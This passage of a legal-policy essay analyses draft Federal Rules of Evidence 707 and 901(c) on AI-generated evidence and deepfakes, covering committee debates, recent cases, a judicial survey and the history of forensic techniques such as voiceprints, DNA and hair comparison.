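Version Three would give the opponent someone to cross-examine, but it would make Rule 707 nearly redundant, since Rule 702 already covers output offered with an expert. Members preferred Version Two. Capra thought good validation tests and unbiased studies might sometimes show reliability without an expert, and that this could happen more often as the technology improved.

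The redraft uses "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated". Its definition, taken from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. The redraft replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a court may judicially notice, such as a driving distance from Google Maps. It spells out the four requirements rather than referring to Rule 702, and it requires reasonable notice to the other side.

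Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, objected that the department uses a different definition of AI, that many tools combine AI with older technology, and that judicial notice is too subjective to protect accepted techniques. Roth expected courts to agree after a while on which technologies qualified. Both are probably right, in that prosecutors would face some years of inconsistent rulings before courts agreed.

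In the drug case, the rule would not cover the copied messages, but it would cover the list of key contacts, because an analyst who told the jury the same thing would be giving an expert opinion. Prosecutors would have to notify the defense and then ordinarily provide an expert to explain to the judge how the tool reliably produced the list. Roth assumed that "provide" would allow an affidavit. If the judge was satisfied, the detective could read the list to the jury with no expert in the room.

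The committee acknowledged this problem in its draft note. An opponent could attack the output with studies, a rival expert or examples of the system contradicting itself, and the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. But a general warning doesn't give jurors an error rate. If the defense could get access to the tool, it could run the same phone data several times to see whether the names changed.

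The draft note also suggests what judges should look at:

- whether the inputs were sufficient, including whether the training data (the examples from which the system learned) represented the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output
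- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it, for example through research licenses
- whether the opponent has learned as much about how it works as a human expert would have had to disclose

The disputes over DNA software raised most of these questions. The judge in Hillary's case excluded a result because the laboratory had never validated the program, and Pickett's lawyers wanted to inspect the source code. With this list, the judge in *Gissantaner* would have had to ask about error rates on samples like the one from the pistol. The list doesn't mention software versions, even though a company may update an AI tool several times between the validation study and the trial.

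### Systems that nobody can explain

Many AI systems learn by adjusting a very large number of internal settings to improve their answers to training examples. Engineers can describe this process but may be unable to explain why the system gave a particular answer. The draft note attributes the difficulty to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself". That is a poor description of most of these systems, because the developer chooses the training method and the settings don't have to change after training.

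The committee advises that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by using an expert to show how the system was trained, and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it makes few errors. An earlier version of this passage, in Furman's December 2025 report, did not mention an expert.

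This is roughly the right approach. A validation study can measure how often a system errs even if no one understands how it works, as with automatic speaker recognition. An explanation can sound convincing and still leave the error rate unknown. Kersta, for example, could explain how he compared voiceprints, but that didn't establish how often he was wrong.

The wording could still cause trouble. The most capable AI systems are usually the hardest to explain, so what the committee treats as an exception may be the usual case. The requirement to show how the system was trained could also be hard to meet, because police departments rarely know how the AI tools they buy were trained, and the company may call that a trade secret. A judge might then exclude a well-tested system's output because its maker wouldn't describe the training.

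The phone tool's training still matters. If the developer tested the tool on the same cases used to train it, the measured error rate would be too low. If the training data came only from large trafficking groups, the results might not apply to a dealer with one supplier. An expert who knew about the training could reveal either problem. But if independent researchers have tested the tool on cases that weren't used to train it and that resemble the one at trial, their results should count for more than an account of how it was built.

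The redraft also seems to require more for an unexplainable system than for others. Elsewhere in the note, the committee says "convincing validation tests" and objective studies may be enough without any expert. For a system nobody can explain, the committee asks for both the tests and an expert on the system's training. This could be deliberate, but the distinction isn't in the text of the rule, so a judge would have to find it in the note.

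### Is anyone offering this evidence yet?

Shapiro told the committee that AI evidence without an expert was an "anticipatory" problem that had yet to appear in court. One witness at the January hearings had also looked for cases in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and found none. The Justice Department would prefer to have no Rule 707. It thinks judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how the parties present evidence.

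Owens disagreed. She said federal defenders were already seeing AI-generated evidence offered without an expert, and referred the committee to examples in Capra's memorandum. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said this was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

Both sides have an interest in the answer, because the rule would give prosecutors more work and defenders a new objection. They may also be counting different things. Generative AI, which produces text or images, is only one kind of AI. A facial recognition match or an analysis of phone contacts could raise the same problem without appearing in a search for generative AI cases.

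A lack of published rulings is also weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. Most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and if no rule clearly entitles the defense to a reliability hearing, judges will hold few hearings and write few opinions. Juries heard hair comparison evidence for decades with little record of dispute. The Federal Judicial Center asked judges about deepfakes in its 2026 survey, so the results don't settle whether this problem exists.

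The two best-known rulings on acknowledged AI evidence come from state courts that apply the *Frye* test, and in both cases the party offering the evidence had called an expert. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the defendant in a Washington State triple murder case wanted to use a phone video of the shooting that his expert had sharpened with AI software. The expert edited videos for a living and had no forensic training. The prosecution's analyst found that the sharpened video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software had supplied most of the picture. The judge excluded the sharpened video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method.

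*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a New York dispute over a family trust. An expert used Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to check his calculation of the losses, but he couldn't remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The judge had Copilot do a similar calculation on three court computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to about $951,000. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on it.

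The three answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, which would hardly matter in a damages award. The lack of a record of what the expert asked Copilot was a much better reason for distrust, because without it nobody could tell whether Copilot had done the right calculation. In a later federal case in Minnesota, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the judge excluded a declaration that a Stanford researcher had drafted with a chatbot's help, because it cited articles that didn't exist. That case concerned how expert testimony was prepared rather than AI output offered as evidence, but it shows that an expert's involvement doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the AI's work.

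These rulings suggest that judges can deal with AI evidence when a party presents it through an expert, but they don't show what would happen without one. If Puloka's lawyers had been in federal court and had called the person who filmed the shooting, that witness might have testified that the sharpened video looked like what had happened. That testimony could have been enough to authenticate the video under Rule 901, and the dispute over the software might have gone to the jury.

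The legal gap exists, and there is some evidence that parties are using it, but nobody has shown how often. The committee could learn more by asking prosecutors and defenders for trial transcripts and notices of evidence, which would cover cases that never produced a ruling.

### Bellin's hearsay alternative

Bellin thinks the existing rules can mostly cope with AI, according to the abstract of his forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable, and courts have ways to deter and detect forgeries. But no rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness, such as a police officer, from telling jurors that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin believes the hearsay rule, which he thought would be the main obstacle to evidence from an accurate lie detector,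 could also solve this problem.

If the hearsay rule treated an AI system's answer like a person's statement, the detective could not repeat the list of key contacts to prove it was correct. Prosecutors would need either a hearsay exception or an expert. An expert could rely on the list if experts in her field would reasonably rely on such lists, but her opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702.

This would be simpler to use than Rule 707. Lawyers make hearsay objections every day, and a judge can often rule on one in seconds without reading a validation study. It would also reverse the default, excluding AI output offered without an expert unless the party offering it found an exception. That would answer the critics who feared that Rule 707 would encourage such evidence.

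The committee has doubted that hearsay is the right category. According to Furman's report, cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts exclude many statements by people who have died or disappeared, so the lack of a witness to question can also be a reason to keep a statement out.

A harder problem is deciding which machines make statements. Courts admit clock times, thermometer readings and telephone records without treating the machine as a speaker, and few people would want to change that. A hearsay rule for AI would therefore need a definition, and the drafters would have to return to the argument over "machine-generated" evidence and "computer-generated conclusions". Even a well-tested system could be difficult to use without an expert. The most likely hearsay exception is Rule 807, which would require the judge to ask how often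 the system is wrong.

In the drug case, the hearsay approach and the redraft would usually produce the same result, because prosecutors would have to find an expert. They differ most when the validation evidence is excellent but no expert is available. Version Two provides for that situation directly, while a hearsay rule would depend on a judge being willing to use a rare exception. If well-validated systems are still uncommon, Bellin's approach is attractive because it is harder to evade. It would become less attractive if courts saw many such systems.

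### Where the rule stands

The committee agreed in May 2026 that its changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but decided not to start one yet. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested having AI experts and others in the field examine the redraft first, and the members agreed unanimously to continue the discussion at their fall meeting. They wanted advice on how to define AI and how a party could prove that AI output was reliable. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the event as a symposium on whether either AI rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable.

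The committee met in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), which deals mainly with deepfakes, reports that the meeting opened with a panel on that subject that included OpenAI and Meta employees, academics and a NIST representative. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the wider AI rules project as held up by concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, and says officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. If the project is shelved, the redraft could still be used later.

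The Standing Committee would have to approve a decision to publish, and it next meets on January 5, 2027, according to *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*, a digest of government notices. Furman had calculated that a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 1, 2028. Publication a year later would move that date to December 1, 2029, which fits the estimate of more than three years in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Until then, a federal defendant who objects to AI output offered without an expert must rely on the existing rules.

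## Draft Rule 901(c): a deepfake rule written and held back

A party who offers a deepfake as evidence is claiming that a camera or microphone recorded a real event. The judge therefore tests the recording only for authenticity under Rule 901, a much lower standard than the reliability test in Rule 702. Rule 707 addresses a different problem, in which a party asks the jury to trust an AI system's conclusion.

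Capra told the Advisory Committee in May 2026 that even when the other side makes a credible claim of fabrication, a witness who recognizes the people in a video can be enough to send the video to the jury. But a witness could also recognize the people in a good fake. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a forthcoming article on this weakness that argues the evidence rules leave authenticity to human judgment and assume, without saying so, that people can tell genuine media from synthetic media.

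### The two steps

The committee's draft Rule 901(c), which Furman set out in his May 2026 report, applies when a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence:

1. The opponent must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fabricated. Merely calling it a deepfake doesn't count.
2. If the opponent does so, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

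The draft rule and its note both put the second burden on the proponent, though the report's summary mistakenly puts it on the opponent at one point. The draft also requires the challenger to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise.

Suppose a restaurant owner sues her former manager for emptying the safe. Her main evidence is a video that an anonymous account sent her. A cook testifies that he recognizes the manager and the office. Under present law, his testimony is probably enough for the jury to see the video.

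The draft makes no difference if the manager only says that anyone can fake a video now. But suppose he has hotel and card records that put him 300 miles away, and an examiner who found signs of editing in the file. A reasonable jury could conclude from that evidence that the video was fabricated, so the owner must then persuade the judge that it is probably genuine. According to the draft note, the cook's testimony would not ordinarily be enough, because a fake could fool the cook too. The owner might need the phone that made the recording, or other footage from that night.

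| Situation | Present law | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Manager offers no evidence of fabrication | Jury sees the video | Jury sees the video |
| He offers some, but the judge thinks the video is probably genuine | Jury sees the video | Jury sees the video |
| He offers some, and the judge thinks it is probably fake, but a reasonable jury could disagree | Jury sees the video | Judge excludes it |
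| No reasonable jury could find it genuine | Judge excludes it | Judge excludes it |

If the judge admits the video, the manager can still present his evidence of fabrication to the jury. Furman compared this to a disputed confession. Even after a judge admits one, the defendant can still tell the jury it was coerced.

Delfino (2025), a law professor, had proposed a larger change, having judges instead of juries decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic. The committee didn't adopt that, but it followed her advice to limit the draft to generative AI, so that a party who had only sharpened a security video would not have to defend it as a possible fake.

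### Who could get past the first step?

Shapiro, of the Justice Department, asked how anyone could present evidence of fabrication if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that other clues might be enough, such as which device a file came from. His memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) quotes Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner who prefers to examine the phone rather than the file. A genuine photo sits in a camera roll among thousands of others, with matching timestamps and system records, while a photo that arrived by email comes without that context.

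This is more promising than relying on detection software. The memorandum also cites a NewsGuard test of videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. After the testers removed the watermarks, three leading chatbots failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 78 to 95 percent of the time. Specialist detectors may do better than chatbots, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned judges not to count on reliable detection.

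A party challenging a recording often doesn't have the device that made it. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California asked to inspect the government's original wiretap equipment because he believed the recordings were fabricated. The judge refused because the government could authenticate the recordings and the defendant could make his argument to the jury. His suspicion may have been baseless, but a defendant with a justified one would face the same obstacle, and draft Rule 901(c) gives challengers no right to inspect anything.

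Furman thought a defendant might satisfy the first step fairly easily, for example by swearing that he isn't the person in the video. Capra said only that the judge would have to find such a statement sufficient. The committee needs to settle whether a sworn denial is enough. If it is, almost anyone can force the other side to prove a recording genuine, even when the other side is a crime victim who received the video from a stranger and never had the device that made it. If it isn't, an innocent person with no alibi may have no way to satisfy the first step.

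A smaller problem is that the manager's hotel records suggest the video is false but don't show what software produced it. The text of the first step requires only evidence of "fabrication", while the draft note calls for evidence of fabrication by generative AI. Furman suggested that the rule might cover every kind of fake, which would avoid this problem and the need for a definition. Capra was reluctant because that would change settled law in other areas, such as the authentication of social media posts.

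### Courts already disagree

New York's highest court considered the problem in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. Four of the seven judges held that the videos were not authenticated by furniture that matched the real room, since most fakes start from real images of real places. They also pointed out that someone who had held the videos had technical skills. The dissenters objected that nobody had offered evidence of fabrication. One of them, Judge Singas, quoted the federal draft as a more sensible approach.

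Iowa's supreme court accepted similar proof. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the recording device. The defendant's lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that this video was one, and the court upheld the conviction.

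The draft would have produced the Iowa result in both cases, unless New York's judges counted technical skill as evidence of fabrication. Such skill shouldn't count for much, because it shows only that someone could have made a fake. The New York majority was right that matching furniture is weaker proof than it used to be. But if a party must rule out fabrication whenever someone involved has technical skill, much genuine evidence will never reach a jury.

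*Burnley v. Valentin* (2026) shows the opposite danger. In a dispute over a settlement, a federal judge in Virginia held a hearing on whether a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge found it authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. That method is sound for ordinary recordings, but it doesn't reliably rule out a cloned voice, which may fool the same witness. Capra believes the draft rule would have changed the outcome, and it might have if the defendant had enough evidence to get past the first step.

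Judges have caught some fakes without a new rule. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in two videos spoke in a monotone and that her mouth didn't match her words. Data in one file indicated that an iPhone 6 had recorded it, but the plaintiffs' account required a much newer phone. Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction.

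The penalty may deter other litigants, but Capra called these videos some of the worst deepfakes ever made. Kolakowski also suspected other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the time, money and technical expertise to investigate them. The case shows that a judge can catch a bad fake, and it gives some reason to think that better ones get through.

### What the survey counted

The committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, to find out how often federal judges face these disputes. In January 2026 the center surveyed district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, along with judges of two specialized courts, and 45 percent responded (931 judges).

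Only 15 judges said a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges. Most of the judges who handle both civil and criminal cases had seen these challenges only in civil cases.

Even some of these may not have involved deepfakes. Four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the case:

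- In one, the court rejected an expert report on AI manipulation because it was late, so it never decided the question.
- In another, the parties were arguing about a zoomed-in clip.
- In the next, the researchers found no dispute about evidence in the court record.
- In the last, from Texas, an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person.

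The Texas case is the most alarming. The government had the charges dismissed without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has established that AI produced the recordings, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can cause serious harm without any judge ruling on whether it is authentic.

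The survey therefore measures reasonably well how often federal judges have to deal with deepfake claims, but it is a poor guide to how many deepfakes parties offer. Judges would report 30 challenges if parties offered 30 fakes over two years and opponents challenged all of them, or if parties offered 600 and opponents challenged one in 20. The count can also be too high, because some challenges are to genuine recordings.

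Still, the low number suggests that videos falsely showing someone committing a crime are uncommon in federal trials. The person shown knows the video is false and will usually say so, so if such videos were common, more than 15 judges would probably have heard about them. The survey is less informative about fakes that nobody in the courtroom can contradict from memory, such as an invented photograph of storm damage. It also missed cases that settled before anyone complained to the judge and left out state courts, which hear most family disputes.

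Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing before looking into one, and 55 percent wanted the rules amended. Judges who had faced one opposed an amendment by 10 to 5. That could mean that present law works well enough, or that the challenges they saw were weak. Fifteen judges are too few to tell, and none of them can know whether they ever admitted a fake that nobody questioned.

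### Are deepfakes different from older forgeries?

In May 2026, the committee divided over whether a rule was needed. One member argued that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that judges have long experience with them. Another said the problem had not yet arisen often, and that anyone who offers a deepfake commits a crime. Shapiro feared that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also expected the technology to look very different in two years.

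Furman agreed that courts have handled forgery well, but thought deepfakes differ because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive when jurors can see or hear them. Rene Valladares, the federal defender on the committee, wanted to publish the draft before deepfakes became a serious problem in federal courts.

The comparison with forgery is partly fair, since a forged signature can be as hard to spot as a fake video, and parties have long called handwriting experts to dispute one. The better argument for the draft is that convincing fakes have become much cheaper to make. When a fake video took a skilled team and a lot of money, few litigants could make one, so a low standard for authentication did little damage. Now an angry spouse can clone a voice at home for almost nothing. Criminal penalties deter some people, but they are less effective when people don't expect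 to get caught.

Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay Capra discusses in the memorandum, accepts that fakes may become cheap and undetectable but sees no need for a new rule. He argues that jurors will learn to distrust recordings and will judge them by the person who presents them. Capra answers that jurors could be fooled for years before that happens. Also, if jurors discount all recordings equally, a genuine video of a crime loses much of its value as evidence.

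Lawyers can exploit that distrust by suggesting that a genuine recording is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Existing law gives judges some protection against this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The draft's first step would give judges a clearer reason to dismiss unsupported claims of fakery, but most judges say they would do so anyway.

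So the second step is the one that requires an amendment. Capra thinks judges would be better than jurors at spotting fakes because they would see many more of them. That is plausible only if judges find out when they were wrong, which rarely happens at trial. The stronger reason to involve the judge is that she can order a forensic examination or hear from experts before the jury sees a video it may be unable to forget.

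### State measures

States have begun to respond in different ways. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This duty is quicker to apply than a new test for admissibility, but it does little when people represent themselves. That matters in family court, where someone might fake a recording of a spouse to win custody of a child. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* says family court judges have already encountered deepfakes.

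The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed its own Rules 707 and 901 as drafts in January 2025, and policymakers in New York, California and Texas are also working on deepfake evidence. Canada has so far chosen guidance instead of a rule. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the council's advice to judges isn't binding and applies existing law. The council advises judges neither to accept a deepfake claim just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without considering it.

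### Finished, but not published

The federal committee decided early on to wait. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Delfino complained that waiting would leave judges without the tools they needed for at least three to five years. But the committee kept drafting. It plans to perfect a rule and hold it "in abeyance" until courts need it. Furman wrote that the committee could then go ahead without delay.

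The plan saves less time than that suggests. The committee already has a draft, on which it had spent six meetings before May 2026, but the draft would still have to go through public comment and every later approval. As with Rule 707, publication in summer 2026 would have meant an effective date of December 1, 2028 at the earliest. If deepfakes became common in 2028 and the committee published the rule that summer, it would take effect in December 2030 on the same timetable.

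Capra suggested publishing the draft at once. The committee could have used the comment period to watch the courts, then withdrawn the rule if few deepfakes appeared. This would have started the slow part of the process early with little downside, though lawyers might have spent months commenting on a rule that was never adopted. One member objected to publishing before the committee was ready to amend, because the public might misunderstand. The confused reception of Rule 707 gives that concern some support, but a clear statement published with the draft could have addressed most of it.

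The committee has also not said what would persuade it to act. If it waits for more reported challenges, it will be relying on the poorest measure of successful fakes. It could instead ask courts to record every serious claim of fabrication and how it ended, including in cases that settle. Erica Yew, a California judge, says she knows of no place where courts can report their encounters with deepfakes.

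The draft has had some influence without taking effect, as the New York dissent shows. State courts and rulemakers can borrow from it at any time.

The October 2026 session in Boston brought Rule 901(c) no closer to taking effect. It remains an unpublished working draft, and the possible shelving that Law360 reported would affect both it and Rule 707.

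## Why some techniques were accepted or excluded too early

The Advisory Committee has had to guess, while drafting its two AI rules, how judges will treat evidence that nobody has tested much. Judges had to decide whether to admit little-tested evidence from six earlier techniques, and their responses varied widely.

| Technique | First use in court | First serious scientific criticism | First independent national review | Settled treatment | Usual proponent | What settled it |
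|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | 1922 (offered, refused) | 1927 | 2003 | Excluded by the 1940s | Defense | Precedent, then statutes and rules |
| Voiceprints | 1966 | 1966 | 1979 | Excluded from 2003 | Prosecution | No known error rate for real cases |
| DNA profiling | 1987 | 1989 | 1992 | Admitted from 1996 | Prosecution | Population data and laboratory standards |
| DNA software | About 2009 | 2016 | 2016 | Usually admitted, not yet settled | Prosecution | Nothing yet |
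| Hair comparison | 1882 | Mid-1970s | 2009 | Long admitted, discredited by 2015 | Prosecution | DNA tests of the same hairs |
| Bullet lead | Mid-1960s | About 2002 | 2004 | Long admitted, dropped in 2005 | Prosecution | The FBI's withdrawal |

These dates give the following lags, in years:

| Technique | First use to criticism | First use to national review | Review to final treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
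| Polygraph | 5 | 81 | Settled about 60 years before the review |
| Voiceprints | 0 | 13 | 24 |
| DNA profiling | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| DNA software | 7 | 7 | Still open |
| Hair comparison | About 93 | 127 | About 6 |
| Bullet lead | About 37 | About 39 | 1 |

Several of the dates are arguable. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed polygraph research in 1983, and counting that review would cut the 81 years to 61. Hair comparison became common only in the 1970s, so criticism arguably came almost at once and the national review about 35 years later. California's highest court accepted the ordinary DNA statistics in 1999, and using that date would lengthen DNA's last interval from four years to seven. The end date for voiceprints is the least certain, because courts had disagreed about them since the 1970s and the 2003 ruling bound nobody outside that case.

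The main contrast is between DNA profiling, which got a national review and a settled answer within about a decade, and voiceprints, which stayed in use for more than twenty years after an unfavorable review. What happened after a review depended partly on who controlled the testing. The FBI ran bullet-lead tests in its own laboratory, so it could stop them. It also kept its examiners from testifying about voiceprints, but state and private examiners continued to do so.

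### The legal standard

The test that judges applied does not fully explain why they accepted or excluded some techniques too early, though lawyers often blame or credit it. California courts both admitted and excluded voiceprints under the general acceptance test, and courts elsewhere did the same under *Daubert*.

Courts also hardly used the general acceptance test for much of the century. *The Stricter Standard* (Jurs and DeVito, 2013) refers to a count in which *Frye* was cited fewer than 15 times in its first 25 years and fewer than 100 times in the next 25. Before *Frye*, some judges had asked only whether the witness had succeeded in an occupation that used the skill, a test that a hair examiner with a steady job would have passed. According to Bernstein, courts applied *Frye* almost exclusively in criminal cases for decades, yet they mostly did not apply it to hair comparison, a technique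 used in criminal cases.

*Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) tried to measure the effect of the standard by looking at how often civil defendants move cases from state to federal court. A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often do this within 30 days. The federal court still applies state injury law but follows federal evidence rules, including *Daubert*. If defense lawyers think *Daubert* is stricter with plaintiffs' experts, they should move cases out of *Frye* courts more often, and they should lose that reason to move once a state adopts *Daubert*.

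Connecticut switched to *Daubert* in 1997, while New York kept *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon's yearly figures show that defendants moved an average of 0.31 percent of Connecticut injury cases to federal court in the three years before 1997 and 0.30 percent in the three years after. In eastern New York, the rate rose from 0.57 to about 0.70 percent. Connecticut's rate therefore fell relative to New York's, as the theory predicts, by about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly half its original level. Cheng and Yoon found that the difference was not statistically significant, but with one rate per district per year, only a very large effect would have been significant.

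Their larger study covered 16 states from 1994 to 2000, with 110 yearly rates. After they allowed for differences between states and years, *Daubert* changed the removal rate by −0.005 percentage points, effectively zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.18 to +0.17. Since the average rate in *Frye* states was 0.78 percent, the results are consistent with a change of up to about a fifth in either direction. Cheng and Yoon concluded that *Daubert* mattered mainly by making judges more aware of bad science, whatever test their state used. That is plausible, but their data fit a modest effect of the standard nearly as well.

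Jurs and DeVito used the same databases as Cheng and Yoon and got the opposite answer. They treated each of about four million lawsuits as a separate observation and started in 1990, before *Daubert*. In 13 *Frye* states, the share of federal injury cases that had come from state court rose from 25.9 to 32.7 percent after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*. As a share of all injury cases filed in state court, removals rose from 0.45 to 0.53 percent. When five of those states later adopted *Daubert* too, the share of federal cases that had come from state court fell from 30.3 to 25.1 percent. Jurs and DeVito also argue that Cheng and Yoon miscounted removals, and that a corrected comparison of Connecticut and New York does show a significant drop.

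These results are suggestive but not decisive, even with four million cases. The federal courts changed standards on the same day in every state, so the first comparison can't separate the effect of *Daubert* from that of anything else that changed around 1993, and more cases wouldn't fix that. The later fall in removals also disappeared when Jurs and DeVito measured it against all state filings. Civil defense lawyers probably did think *Daubert* was stricter. But criminal defendants can't move a state prosecution to federal court to get a different evidence rule, so neither study bears directly on polygraphs or hair evidence.

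The best evidence on criminal cases comes from Groscup, Penrod and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*. They coded 693 criminal appeals from the five and a half years on either side of *Daubert*, counting a state as changed only when it adopted the decision. Judges wrote more about *Daubert* after the change, but the share of disputed experts admitted at trial went only from 75.4 percent to 72.2 percent, an insignificant difference.

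However, that average includes a lot of routine testimony. About a third of the experts testified about police procedures, such as how drug dealers work. For scientific experts, the admission rate at trial fell from 66 to 50 percent. The sample included only 136 such experts, so the drop could be chance, but it is too large to conclude that the standard made no difference.

### Which side offered the evidence

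Groscup and colleagues also found that, in the appealed cases, trial judges had admitted 95.8 percent of the prosecution's experts and 7.8 percent of the defense's. Most of this gap comes from which rulings defendants appeal. A convicted defendant can complain that the judge admitted the prosecution's expert or excluded his own, but he has no reason to complain about rulings he won. The figures would therefore be lopsided even if every trial judge were fair. The appeals courts moved both rates about 11 points in the defendant's favor, to 85.1 percent for the prosecution's experts and 18.8 percent for the defense's.

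Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, is more useful here because he also looked at trial courts. He read the criminal opinions citing *Daubert* from July 1993 to August 1999, and he and an assistant sampled half of the federal civil ones. The table shows how often the challenger won:

| Challenge | Federal trial courts | Federal appeals courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendant challenges prosecution expert | 0 of 12 excluded, 1 restricted | 6 of 67 | About a quarter of 211 |
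| Prosecution challenges defense expert | 28 of 42 | 44 of 54 | About three quarters of 70 |
| Civil defendant challenges plaintiff's expert | Nearly two thirds | Nearly two thirds | 40 percent |

The defendants won just ten appeals over excluded experts. In seven of them, including two about polygraphs, they got only a new hearing on reliability. Only one of the ten clearly led to a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded the expert.

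*Daubert* also drew far more attention to experts in civil cases than in criminal ones. Risinger compared the number of federal trial court opinions citing *Daubert* with the number citing *Frye* in the six years before it. The number increased about fivefold in criminal cases and 34-fold in civil cases. *A Tale of Two Dauberts* collects similar observations from other evidence scholars, including Margaret Berger, who saw rigorous gatekeeping in civil cases and no sign of it in criminal ones.

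Risinger concedes that the parties may offer evidence of different quality. Prosecutors might mostly call dependable experts, and defendants might object to everything. The history of the six techniques suggests this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Judges admitted prosecutors' hair comparison and bullet lead evidence for decades without a study of how often a match was misleading. Defendants who offered polygraph results could cite dozens of weak studies, but judges usually excluded the results.

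Who offered the evidence still doesn't explain every outcome. Prosecutors lost on voiceprints in Washington and California, and on DNA statistics in several states. In *Angleton*, the judge excluded a voiceprint offered by the defense. Prosecutors' backing seems to have delayed scrutiny of a technique more than it protected the technique once courts examined it.

### Whose opinion counted, and who could pay for it

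Polygraphs and voiceprints had the support of the people who used them, but not of scientists in general. Which group a court counted as the scientific community therefore explains much about how it ruled on these techniques, including why *Hodo* and *Kelly* came out differently in the same state.

Consulting a broad scientific community would have done little to help judges assess bullet lead evidence. Chemists would have correctly told them that the FBI's measurements were sound, but chemists couldn't say what a match between bullets meant. With DNA statistics, consulting a broad community led some courts to exclude a calculation that later data supported.

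Courts also can't consult an outside community unless someone brings its members to testify. In the appeals that Groscup and colleagues studied, 66 percent of the appellants, nearly all of them defendants, had called no expert. The prosecution had called none in about a fifth of the cases. Voiceprints also spread mostly without opposing experts.

Yet the same study found no relationship between whether the defense lawyer was private or public and whether judges admitted an expert. This is weaker evidence against the money explanation than it seems, because a client who can pay a lawyer may have no money left for a geneticist. The individual cases are better counterexamples. The prosecution in *Frye* won without calling a rival scientist, and the defense in *Williams* lost even though it could list more scientists against voiceprints than for them.

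A party that pays for an expert usually wants one who supports its case. *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (Faigman, 2025) describes a company Faigman cofounded to provide independent peer review of experts' reports. Some lawyers liked the service, but many preferred feedback that supported the position they planned to argue. Judges were reluctant to hire a for-profit firm, and the company closed in 2020. More money for experts would not reliably produce the agreement between opposing experts that exposed the errors in *Castro*.

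Faigman puts much of the blame on judges' lack of scientific training. In 2023, only 6.6 percent of American law school applicants had majored in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A survey of 400 state judges, summarized by Cheng and Yoon, found that they poorly understood error rates and what it means to test a theory. This lack of training is a problem, but it can't explain why voiceprints and DNA had such different histories, since judges were about equally untrained for both. It may explain why judges relied so heavily on substitutes for evaluating the science, such as an expert's credentials or another court's ruling.

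### Known answers

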